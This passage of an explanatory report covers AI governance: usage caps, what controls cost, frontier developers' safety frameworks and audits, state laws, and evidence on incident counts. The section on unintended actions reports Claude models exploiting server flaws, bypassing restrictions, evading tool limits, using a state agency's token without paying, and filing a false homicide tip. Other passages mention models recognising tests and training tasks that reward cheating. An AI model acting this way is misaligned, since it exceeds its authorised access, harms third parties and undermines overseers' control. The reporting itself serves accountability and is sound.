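Employees also find ways around caps. According to 龙, employees at a Dutch consumer goods and health technology company draft ideas in a Copilot chatbot that has no usage charge, then give the final task to a more expensive tool. This is probably good for the company. Using a personal account would be worse. Willison gets about $1,000 of monthly usage from each of two suppliers for $100, because they subsidise individual subscriptions. An engineer who has reached her cap could buy the same subscription and put company code into it, so a cap meant to save money on tokens could lead to shadow AI.

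Databricks has used both strict and loose limits. In June 2026 its head of engineering, Nikita Shamgunov, said that the company did not cap its engineers' AI budgets, according to 张. But in a July post, *How Databricks manages its own coding agent spend with Unity AI Gateway*, Agrawal, Cao and colleagues explained that every engineer once had a monthly limit and had to request an increase after reaching it, as between 500 and 1,000 engineers did every month. Increases were permanent, so someone who had worked on one expensive project kept a high limit.

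Agrawal and colleagues concluded that one number could not do two jobs. A limit low enough to catch a runaway program within hours would constantly interrupt normal work. Databricks therefore introduced two:

limit at any moment = the lower of (spending so far this month + one increment) and the monthly maximum

Suppose the increment is $100 and the maximum is $2,000. An engineer who has spent $600 by the morning can spend another $100 before the system stops her. She can then raise the limit by $100 with one click, which confirms that she meant to spend the money. A runaway program cannot click the button, so it can waste at most $100. Once she reaches $2,000, she needs her manager to approve a higher maximum, which expires when the project ends.

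This design addresses much of the objection to caps, as long as engineers read the message before clicking. Databricks also suggests moving people who reach a limit to a cheaper model instead of cutting them off. Snowflake's option of revoking access is harsher. If the budget covers a whole service, one team's overspending could stop everyone's work. But revoking access suits an overnight experiment that nobody urgently needs.

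No company seems to have published figures on how much useful work its employees did before and after a cap. Agrawal and colleagues report that engineers "stopped rationing" their use under the new limits, but give no output figures, and the dollar amounts in their post are illustrative. AT&T's result concerns routing rather than a cap. Uber's cap followed an executive's comment, reported by Landymore, that AI was not producing clear productivity gains relative to its cost, but the comment is not a measurement.

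A large company could run the test fairly easily. It could choose 20 of 40 similar engineering teams at random, cap only those teams for three months and compare how many of each group's finished changes were still in use a month later. Counting lines of code would not work, because agents can produce any amount of code. The company would also need to watch for teams moving work to personal accounts.

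Some companies want to give larger AI budgets to people who use them well. The Information's *Cognition’s Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers* reports that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, is trying to measure who does. The idea is sensible, but it depends on a good measure of useful output, which most companies lack, and with a poor one it could become another leaderboard.

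### What governance itself costs

Controls cost money too, mainly in staff time, delay and audits. According to the Linux Foundation, organisations that manage more than $100 million of technology spending have FinOps teams of 8–10 employees and 3–10 contractors on average. If each person costs $150,000 a year, the team costs $1.65 million to $3 million, so it has to save up to 3% of a $100 million budget to pay for itself. That seems achievable if changing the default model can cut spending on coding agents by 30%, though the engineers might have made that change without a FinOps team.

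Approval queues can cost more than they appear to, because the expense is spread over many people. If each request at Databricks took a total of 40 minutes of staff time, at $100 an hour, 500 to 1,000 requests a month would have cost about $33,000 to $67,000. The queue would have been worthwhile if it prevented one $100,000 accident a month, but not if it mostly approved normal work, as Agrawal and colleagues say it did.

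Delay is often the largest cost of a review and the easiest to leave out. With routing, the bank's dispute agent would save about $408,000 a year compared with staff, or $34,000 a month. Suppose a full review takes three months, uses $60,000 of staff time and includes a $40,000 outside audit. The delay adds $102,000 in lost savings, just over half of the $202,000 total.

The bank can compare that with the losses it expects the review to prevent. If the agent will run for three years, the review has to prevent about $67,000 of losses a year to break even. At $400 for each wrongly refused claim, that is about 170 claims a year, or one in 300. Finding a serious fault in how the agent handles cancelled flights could easily prevent that many. Counting customers' losses as well could justify a longer review.

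The first of the three months of testing will probably reveal more faults than the last, but each month costs $34,000 in delayed savings. After the first month, the bank could let the agent handle 500 simple claims, with staff checking every decision, while the review continues. It would get some of the savings early and learn about faults that the test cases had missed.

The estimate of prevented losses will remain the least certain number in the calculation. The bank knows what it paid the auditor, but it can only guess what would have happened without the audit. The same problem complicates the debate over the cost of financial-control laws. A finance director who counts only invoiced costs will tend to spend too little on controls, while a supplier of controls has an incentive to exaggerate the losses they prevent. The bank can improve its guess by recording each fault that reviewers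 find, how many claims it would have affected, and whether ordinary monitoring would have caught it anyway.

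## How do the companies that build the most capable AI govern themselves?

A bank can roughly estimate what a faulty dispute agent would cost. That is much harder for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, because some of the harms they worry about have never happened. A model might help terrorists make a biological weapon, for example, or escape its developer's control.

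Most of the people such a disaster would hurt have no connection to the developer. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion a year. Its shareholders would lose money on a safeguard costing $2 billion a year that removed the risk, even though it would prevent $5 billion a year in expected damage.

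Developers also use their own models before releasing them, so a check just before release comes too late for some risks. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report stated that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its own software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, describes a pilot study of the dangers from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part.

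### From a threshold to a decision

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer states in advance which dangerous abilities would require it to add safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from 2023, and the latest version took effect in July 2026. The release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how such a framework works:

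1. **Threshold.** One threshold was whether a model could substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. **Tests.** Anthropic tested Opus 4 for this ability and could not rule it out.
3. **Safeguards.** Anthropic applied its stricter "ASL-3" standard. This meant stronger security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and measures to block a narrow range of dangerous requests.
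4. **Decision.** The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, had the final say on whether the safeguards were good enough.

Anthropic applied the safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model crossed the threshold. This was sensible, because proof might have come only after somebody had misused the model.

Anthropic could relax a requirement only by changing the policy, which the board of directors could approve after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. Eight days before the release of Opus 4, an amended version took effect that no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders. The amendment may have been justified, since it is very hard to defend a system against the experts who run it. But Anthropic wrote the requirement, amended it and decided whether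 it had complied.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deals with exceptions more directly. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone he designates can accept the remaining risk, and the board can reverse that decision. Neither company needed outside approval to make an exception.

The tests are another weak point. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. It can also be hard to measure whether a model has crossed a threshold, as was later the case with Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research.

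### The proposal for internal audit

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose a permanent team to check whether a company follows its own framework. They found little evidence that existing outside checks, such as tests of particular models and security certificates, covered how the whole company manages risk.

The internal audit team would be the third line in the three lines model. Its head, the chief audit executive, would report directly to the board, which would also approve the audit plan. A safety team usually designs tests and safeguards and reports to the managers who decide on releases, so it cannot independently judge its own work.

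Anthropic's training of its models illustrates the difference between a safety team and an auditor. Models practise on simulated tasks, some of which accidentally reward cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in April 2026, the company stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. The company also admitted that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. A safety team would build the warning system, while an auditor would check a sample of the dismissed warnings and tell the board if the reviewers had been wrong.

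Gomez and colleagues divide the possible scope into three levels. The questions in the table are illustrations:

| Level | What auditors would examine | Example question | How quickly the findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous abilities, and filters on harmful outputs | Does the filter still work if a user disguises the request? | Quickly, as people find new ways round safeguards |
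| System | Access, logging, monitoring, security and incident response | Does monitoring cover test runs as well as employees' coding agents? | More slowly |
| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions and powers to override controls | Who accepted the remaining risk, and what evidence did they see? | Slowest |

Model audits examine the danger most directly, but they are also the most expensive and the most likely to delay a release. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit's results could be three models out of date. They suggest auditing different parts of the company at different intervals.

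Auditors need access to secrets because they can't tell whether a monitoring system works by reading only policy documents. But every extra person with access to a model's code or weights is a security risk. One solution is for an internal chief audit executive to work with outside specialists, who would see only what their part of the audit required. The company could also require the specialists to work on its own secure computers for a limited time.

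The proposal is plausible, but Gomez and colleagues did not test it at a frontier developer. Evidence from other industries is also thin, and mostly concerns how managers perceive risk. Internal auditors are employees, so they may hesitate to criticise a founder who controls the company. Too few people may understand both auditing and frontier AI.

### Unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, bypassed restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government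 agencies.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a scientific tool it needed on a university's website, so it found a flaw that let it run commands on the university's server. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5 obtained an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database without paying the fee.

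The best-documented case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that had been on sale since October 2025. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general.

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area. The website contained no description of a suspect. The model submitted the form with the name and contact fields blank.

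The tip did little harm because it ended up marked as spam and never reached an investigator. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The delay had two parts:

- Anthropic took 72 days to notice. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, gives the date of discovery as 28 September.
- It took another nine days to tell the police, who say they heard on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Anthropic gives the date as 8 October, after it had finished its technical review.

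The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Nine days is a long time to withhold a known false statement in a murder case, but the failure to detect it seems worse, because Anthropic could not report the statement until it had found it.

Anthropic had already been looking for incidents like this. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during three cybersecurity tests run by an outside company. In August it built a classifier to block attempts to escape a test environment, and searched recent internal tests for escapes. The search would probably have missed the false tip, because it covered unreleased models, and Haiku 4.5 was an older model using internet access it was allowed to have.

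Anthropic admitted in August that its earlier monitoring had missed tests, especially those run by outside companies. It had generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. While preparing material for METR, Anthropic also found a fourth cybersecurity incident that its first search had missed. It then extended the search to 481 million records.

After the October cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. This is a strong preventive control, because a model without internet access can't send a form to the police, even if its instructions leave something out. But it doesn't cover every agent that employees use for ordinary work. Anthropic was also moving those agents to central infrastructure with stronger containment and changing how it trains its models.

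Anthropic also built software to block such actions, and in the company's tests it stopped every case in the report. This is weak evidence that it would stop future cases, because the company already knew what it was looking for. A better test would use actions the software's designers had not seen.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. That explanation doesn't fit the false tip well, and Anthropic thinks the model was probably just producing example content in that case. The two causes call for different controls. Training a model to stop at obstacles might have protected the state agency's database, but the model met no obstacle when it submitted the police form.

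Outsiders know most of this only because Anthropic published it. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, called the disclosure encouraging but said it showed the need for independent verification.

### METR's criticism of the August risk report

Anthropic's policy also requires it to publish risk reports every three to six months. The August 2026 report covered, among other subjects, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster research could leave developers less time to find problems in each model before the next one arrives.

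Anthropic crosses the relevant threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause (summarised in Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

Anthropic's public report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

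METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's wording was consistent with its best estimate but still misleading, because readers of the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to the threshold or that the company thought it might have crossed that threshold. The difference between the estimate (1.97) and the threshold (2) is also far smaller than the uncertainty. METR's later estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

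That estimate comes from a separate and much larger study, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half people full-time, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but said 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They guessed AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

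Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, particularly for a company that worries about the speed of AI progress, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. METR was at least able to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

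METR took no payment for its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The larger limit on METR's independence was Anthropic's control over its access. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. METR had also criticised Anthropic earlier, when its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

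It is unclear whether the criticism changed any decision. In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR may have influenced the timing, or Anthropic may have updated its own forecast.

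### The dismissals at OpenAI

A developer's employees can criticise it and often know more than an outside reviewer, but the company can fire them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both sides' accounts of the firings. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

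The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both sides could be partly right. A company has to protect its secrets even from well-meaning employees, and a researcher who works with an outside evaluator may share more than the company has approved. But if staff can't tell what they are allowed to share, they may stop raising concerns, whether or not OpenAI intended that. The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. It would help to know what the researchers shared, what their instructions were, and whether OpenAI had dismissed people outside the safety teams for similar conduct.

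Outside scrutiny has had some effect on OpenAI, which extended the coverage of its internal monitoring after an external test in 2026 found gaps.

### What three state laws require

Frontier developers' frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California, New York (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026) and Illinois (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026) now have laws about them. All three laws place their main duties on the largest developers. California and New York set the threshold at annual revenue of more than $500 million.

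| Law | In force | Main duties inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 |

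SB 53 goes furthest in regulating a company's internal arrangements. The framework it requires must explain how the developer will make sure staff follow it and how the developer handles catastrophic risks from using its models internally. If the developer makes a significant change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An amendment like the one before the release of Opus 4 would therefore need a public explanation, though not state approval.

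SB 53 also requires the developer to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and to keep its directors informed about the reports. The law protects safety staff who take certain serious concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on that list, so it is doubtful that the law would protect a researcher who took the same concern to METR.

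The reporting deadlines would probably not have applied to the false murder tip. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Even for an incident that qualifies, California's 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers it. Anthropic told the police nine days after discovering the tip, which would have met California's deadline but not New York's. Neither deadline would have shortened the 72 days before the discovery. An audit of Anthropic's monitoring might have shortened that period by revealing how few of its tests the company watched, but Illinois does not require the first audits until 2028.

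## Do organisations with stronger controls have fewer AI incidents?

Good controls very probably prevent some AI incidents. It is hard to measure how many, because nobody has a reliable count of AI incidents.

### How people count AI incidents

Most of the numbers come from the AI Incident Database, from a monitor run by the OECD, or from surveys of companies.

| Source | What it counts | How it finds incidents | What it misses |
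|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part | People submit public reports and editors review them | Anything an organisation kept private |
| OECD monitor | Actual harm ("incidents") and potential harm ("hazards") | Software groups news articles into events and language models classify them | Anything the news did not cover |
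| Company surveys | Whatever the respondent considers an incident | Executives and staff answer questions | Anything the respondent never heard about |

The two public counts of AI incidents are very different. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the OECD monitor recorded 435 in a single month at the start of 2026.

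The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, while the database also accepts near misses, so the OECD's definition isn't obviously looser. The gap probably has more to do with method. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the software will probably misclassify an article as a separate event if it appears more than four days after the original. The monitor may therefore count a long scandal several times.

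Any count also depends on where one incident ends and the next begins. If Air Canada's chatbot had misled 100 passengers about bereavement fares, that could count as one incident or 100. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an unsettled question. It also reports that laws define reportable incidents differently. The EU's AI Act covers serious harm that has already happened, such as a death. California's law also covers some cases in which nobody is hurt, such as a frontier model deceiving its developer to get round controls, making a catastrophe more likely.

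Many recorded incidents are of little use for judging any organisation's controls. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined 499 incidents in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* and found that malicious use was a common cause. A criminal who clones a voice to trick a bank's customer is not subject to internal controls such as a review board. Li and colleagues also point out that the databases they used record single events, so they tend to miss harm that builds up slowly, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking.

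The AI Incident Database also leaves out many cases in which a control worked. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a robot that behaves dangerously. If a nearby worker cuts the power, the event counts as a near miss. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, the event usually doesn't count at all. An organisation's built-in safeguards may therefore appear in the database when they fail, but usually not when they work.

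None of these sources gives a rate of incidents per system in use, because none records how many AI systems there are or how often people use them. Entries in the AI Incident Database rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. Recorded incidents per use would have fallen by 22% if the use of AI doubled over that period, but risen by 29% if use grew by only 20%. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as safety rates without a measure of exposure.

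Surveys have the same problem. EY's figure for large US companies that had experienced a harmful AI incident counts a company with two AI systems the same as one with 500.

### Why better monitoring can make a company look worse

Suppose Firm A has 100 AI incidents in a year and detects 20% of them, so it records 20. Firm B has 50 incidents and detects 80%, so it records 40. Firm B therefore records twice as many incidents as Firm A, even though it has half as many.

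The same thing could happen to one company over time. If Firm A halved its incidents and improved its detection to 80%, its recorded total would double. Anthropic, for example, learned of more incidents in 2026 partly because it searched more of its records. A manager whose bonus depended on a low recorded total would have an incentive to switch off the monitoring. Customers and regulators can create the same incentive if they treat every disclosure as a sign of decline.

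A company can estimate how many incidents it misses by looking for them in two independent ways. Suppose Firm B's monitoring finds 40 incidents, a separate review of customer complaints finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. Monitoring caught 24 of the 30 incidents that customers complained about, or 80%. If it caught the same share of all incidents, the total is 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50.

This estimate will be too low if both methods miss the same incidents. For instance, customers may not complain if they don't know that an AI system wrongly refused their claim, and monitoring may miss those refusals too.

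Automated monitoring can also miss many incidents, even at companies that take it seriously. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. So an outsider being the first to report an incident doesn't prove that nobody was monitoring the system.

### A study of 480 incidents

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) used the AI Incident Database to study whether organisations had governance in place when their systems failed. They started with 1,365 records and kept the 480 from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to governing a system after launch, excluding scams, misinformation, copyright disputes and other cases that fitted poorly.

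Software then searched the news reports and the database's own fields for evidence on nine legal or framework provisions. Two came from the EU's AI Act, five from NIST's framework and two from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The main results were:

- In 77.1% of incidents, there was no evidence of the monitoring after launch that the AI Act requires from developers of high-risk systems.
- In 57.5%, somebody recalled, suspended or removed the system, but typically only after the harm and under outside pressure.
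- The GDPR applied to 219 incidents, and in 92.2% of those the public record contained too little information to judge.

These results are based on public evidence, and a journalist who covers a chatbot's mistake has little reason to describe the company's monitoring software. A company could therefore have had good monitoring and still received a poor rating. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027, so a 2021 incident that the researchers call "non-compliant" didn't break them.

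Internal monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the other 456. Mumtaz and colleagues rated 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as meeting the EU monitoring duty at least in part, compared with 5.3% of the others. They rated 95.8% of the internally detected incidents as having high or moderate alignment with NIST's framework, compared with 58.1% of the others.

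There was evidence of monitoring in 21 of the 24 EU incidents and about 24 of the 456 others, or about 45 in total. In more than half of those 45, somebody else found the problem first.

Mumtaz and colleagues note that 24 is a small number, and that organisations with internal monitoring may be better governed in other ways. They also think the database probably misses many incidents that companies find and fix privately, which would make the 24 unrepresentative. A statistical test showed that chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 times, but the test can't rule out these other explanations. The researchers still think it plausible that monitoring directly improves compliance.

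The incident coding is a bigger problem. The software used how an incident was detected as part of its evidence on whether the company met the EU monitoring duty. A company whose own monitoring found the incident would therefore tend to get a good rating almost automatically. This produced some of the gap, and the published figures don't show how much.

The NIST result doesn't fully solve this, because one of the five NIST provisions also concerns monitoring. A better check would be to have experts re-rate the incidents without knowing who discovered them.

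The study also can't show whether monitoring prevents incidents, because every case in it is an incident. Suppose 1,000 AI systems would each cause one incident if unmonitored, and half of them have monitoring that prevents 90% of their incidents. The unmonitored systems would cause 500 incidents and the monitored ones 50, so 9% of incidents would involve monitored systems. That share would also be 9% if monitoring prevented nothing and only one system in eleven had it. The actual figure, 45 of 480 or about 9%, is consistent with both possibilities.

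Mumtaz and colleagues suggest that organisations should start with continuous monitoring, and estimate that compliance with the EU duty could rise from below 10% to above 85%. The advice is sensible, because a company can't fix a failure it doesn't know about. But the estimate is of how many incidents would get a good rating, so there could still be just as many incidents.

### IBM's studies of breached organisations

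IBM's yearly study of data breaches has more information about particular controls. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collects the data, and IBM pays for the study and analyses the results. IBM (2026) covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The table compares it with IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). Most of the 2026 figures come from ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), which examines the 2026 report in detail.

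| Measure | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations in the study, all of them breached | 600 | 602 |
| Had a breach of an AI model or application | 13% | 21% |
| Lacked proper AI access controls, among those with an AI breach | 97% | 92% |
| Had no finished AI governance policy | 63% | 68% |
| Had a security incident involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |
| Average cost of a breach involving shadow AI | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |
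| Average cost of any breach | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |

Year-to-year changes are hard to interpret because each edition covers different organisations. The share with no policy fell from 41% to 35%, while the share still writing one rose from 22% to 33%. The jump in shadow AI could partly be because organisations got better at noticing it, like Firm B. But ComplexDiscovery reports that regular audits for unapproved AI became less common, so shadow AI itself probably increased too.

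Access controls determine who can use an AI model and its data. The finding that 92% of breached organisations lacked them is, by itself, very little evidence that they help. If 92% of all organisations lacked these controls, the breached ones would be no different from the rest. Far fewer than 92% of the other organisations would have to lack them for the figure to suggest that they help.

IBM provides part of this comparison. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 40% of the organisations in the study used access controls on AI models and data. That makes it possible to work out roughly how common AI breaches were in each group:

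| | With AI access controls | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 241 | 361 |
| Had an AI breach | 10 | 116 |
| Share with an AI breach | 4% | 32% |

This is a big difference, and much better evidence than the 92%, but there are several reasons to doubt that access controls caused most of it.

The questions may not match. Someone whose AI system has been breached will naturally conclude that its access controls weren't "proper", even if it had some. IBM's 2025 report refers to organisations that lacked "proper" controls, while the press release, IBM (2025), refers to organisations that had none.

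Organisations that control access to their AI probably also have better security in general, so some of their protection may come from ordinary security work rather than AI governance. For example, they may have safer cloud settings. Faulty cloud settings and weaknesses in connected applications and plug-ins were among the most common causes of AI breaches in the 2026 study, at 27% each.

Finally, every organisation in the table had a breach of some kind, so the study leaves out any whose controls prevented all breaches. The effect of access controls among organisations in general could therefore be larger or smaller than the table suggests.

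The study behind IBM's 2025 press release included only breached organisations, so it couldn't support the release's claim that ungoverned systems "are more likely to be breached".

IBM acknowledges that the researchers didn't choose organisations at random, that the sample probably favours those with mature security programmes, and that margins of error don't apply. IBM also sells security products, including tools for controlling access.

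### Are well-governed companies just well run?

IBM's 2025 report also found that breaches cost $147,097 (about 3%) less than average at organisations with AI governance policies, and $191,893 (about 4%) less at those with AI governance technology. These figures cover only breaches that had already happened, so they are not evidence that governance makes breaches rarer.

IBM's figures may not be evidence that governance saves money either. IBM examined 30 factors one at a time, without adjusting for the others. All 21 protective measures on its list were associated with lower breach costs. For quantum security tools, the difference was $196,951. These tools mainly protect data against future attacks by quantum computers, which nobody was using to break into companies in 2024, so they are unlikely to have saved almost $200,000 per breach. More likely, the companies that buy them have large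 security budgets and handle all breaches better. The same could be true of companies with AI governance policies.

This problem is called confounding, and it can make a control look effective when it has no effect. Imagine 100 well-run companies, of which 80 have an AI policy, and 100 badly run companies, of which 20 have one. Each year 10% of the well-run companies and 30% of the badly run ones have an AI incident, whether or not they have a policy. The 100 companies with a policy would have 14 incidents (8 at well-run companies and 6 at badly run ones), while the 100 without one would have 26. A survey would find that companies with policies had about half as many incidents, even though the policies did nothing.

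IBM found that breaches cost $670,000 more at organisations with high levels of shadow AI than at those with little or none. That could be because shadow AI makes breaches worse, or because organisations that don't know which AI tools their employees use are also slow to notice an intruder.

Incidents can also lead organisations to adopt controls. In IBM's 2026 study, more than half of the organisations planned to invest in AI security and governance tools after their breach. A survey a year later might find that organisations with these tools were more likely to have had a recent breach, and a careless reader could conclude that the tools were useless or harmful. Organisations that use the most AI may also have both the most controls and the most incidents. A simple comparison can therefore make governance look either less or more effective than it is.

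Claims that governance raises revenue or cuts costs face these problems too. EY's surveys have linked better AI governance with business benefits, including self-reported savings. But a company that already makes a lot of money from AI can afford a larger governance team and has more reason to want one. An optimistic executive may also rate both the company's controls and its results highly. A convincing study would measure governance first, then use company accounts rather than executives' impressions to check whether revenue grew faster than at similar companies over the following years.

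### A test that could show cause

The best way to find out whether a control prevents incidents is to introduce it in some places before others, in random order, and count incidents the same way throughout.

Suppose an insurer has 24 claims teams that all use the same AI assistant, and it wants to know whether a second employee should read each file before the company rejects a claim. It divides the teams at random into four groups of six and introduces the second reader one group at a time:

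| Group | Jan–Feb | Mar–Apr | May–Jun | Jul–Aug | Sep–Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | No | No | Yes |

This is called a stepped-wedge design. Because the order is random, well-run teams are no more likely than badly run ones to get the second reader early. The insurer can also compare teams with and without the control in the same month, so a storm in March or a new version of the assistant in July is less likely to distort the result. Every team eventually gets the control, which makes it easier for managers who believe in the control to accept the test.

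The insurer has to count errors in a way that doesn't depend on the control. If it counted the errors that second readers reported, the teams with a second reader would look worse, as Firm B did. A separate group of experts could check 100 randomly chosen final decisions from each team every month, without knowing which teams had the control. The insurer would define a wrong decision before the test began and keep the same definition throughout.

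Over ten months the experts would check 24,000 decisions, half of them from teams with a second reader. If 2% of decisions are normally wrong and a second reader halves that, they would find about 240 wrong decisions from the teams without a second reader and 120 from the teams with one. Chance would be very unlikely to produce such a large difference. If the second reader prevents only one error in ten, they would find about 240 and 216, and chance could easily explain the gap. The insurer would need somewhat more data than this simple comparison does, to allow for differences between teams and changes over time.

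If employees move between teams, they could take their new habits with them and distort the result. The first readers might also become less careful because they know someone else will look at the file, but the test should include this because it is part of the control's real effect. The result would apply only to second readers at this insurer. Experiments on single controls can't show how much a policy, a review board and an audit achieve together.

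A test like this works for common errors but not for rare disasters. Suppose one company in 100 has a severe AI incident each year, and a control would halve that rate. Researchers would need to follow more than 9,000 companies for a year, half of them with the control, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. No single company could run such a test, and companies would have to agree on what counts as a severe incident before they could pool their records.

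Near misses are much more common than disasters, so researchers could learn from them sooner. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries count near misses systematically, while AI has no widely used system for doing so. But a control that reduces near misses might not reduce disasters by the same amount, especially if the disasters have different causes.

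## Which controls have been tested on AI, and what did the tests find?

Human review is probably the control that researchers have tested most on AI. They usually give volunteers advice that is sometimes wrong and count how often the volunteers accept it. Many of the volunteers are doctors, partly because researchers can choose cases with a known diagnosis.

### Automation bias

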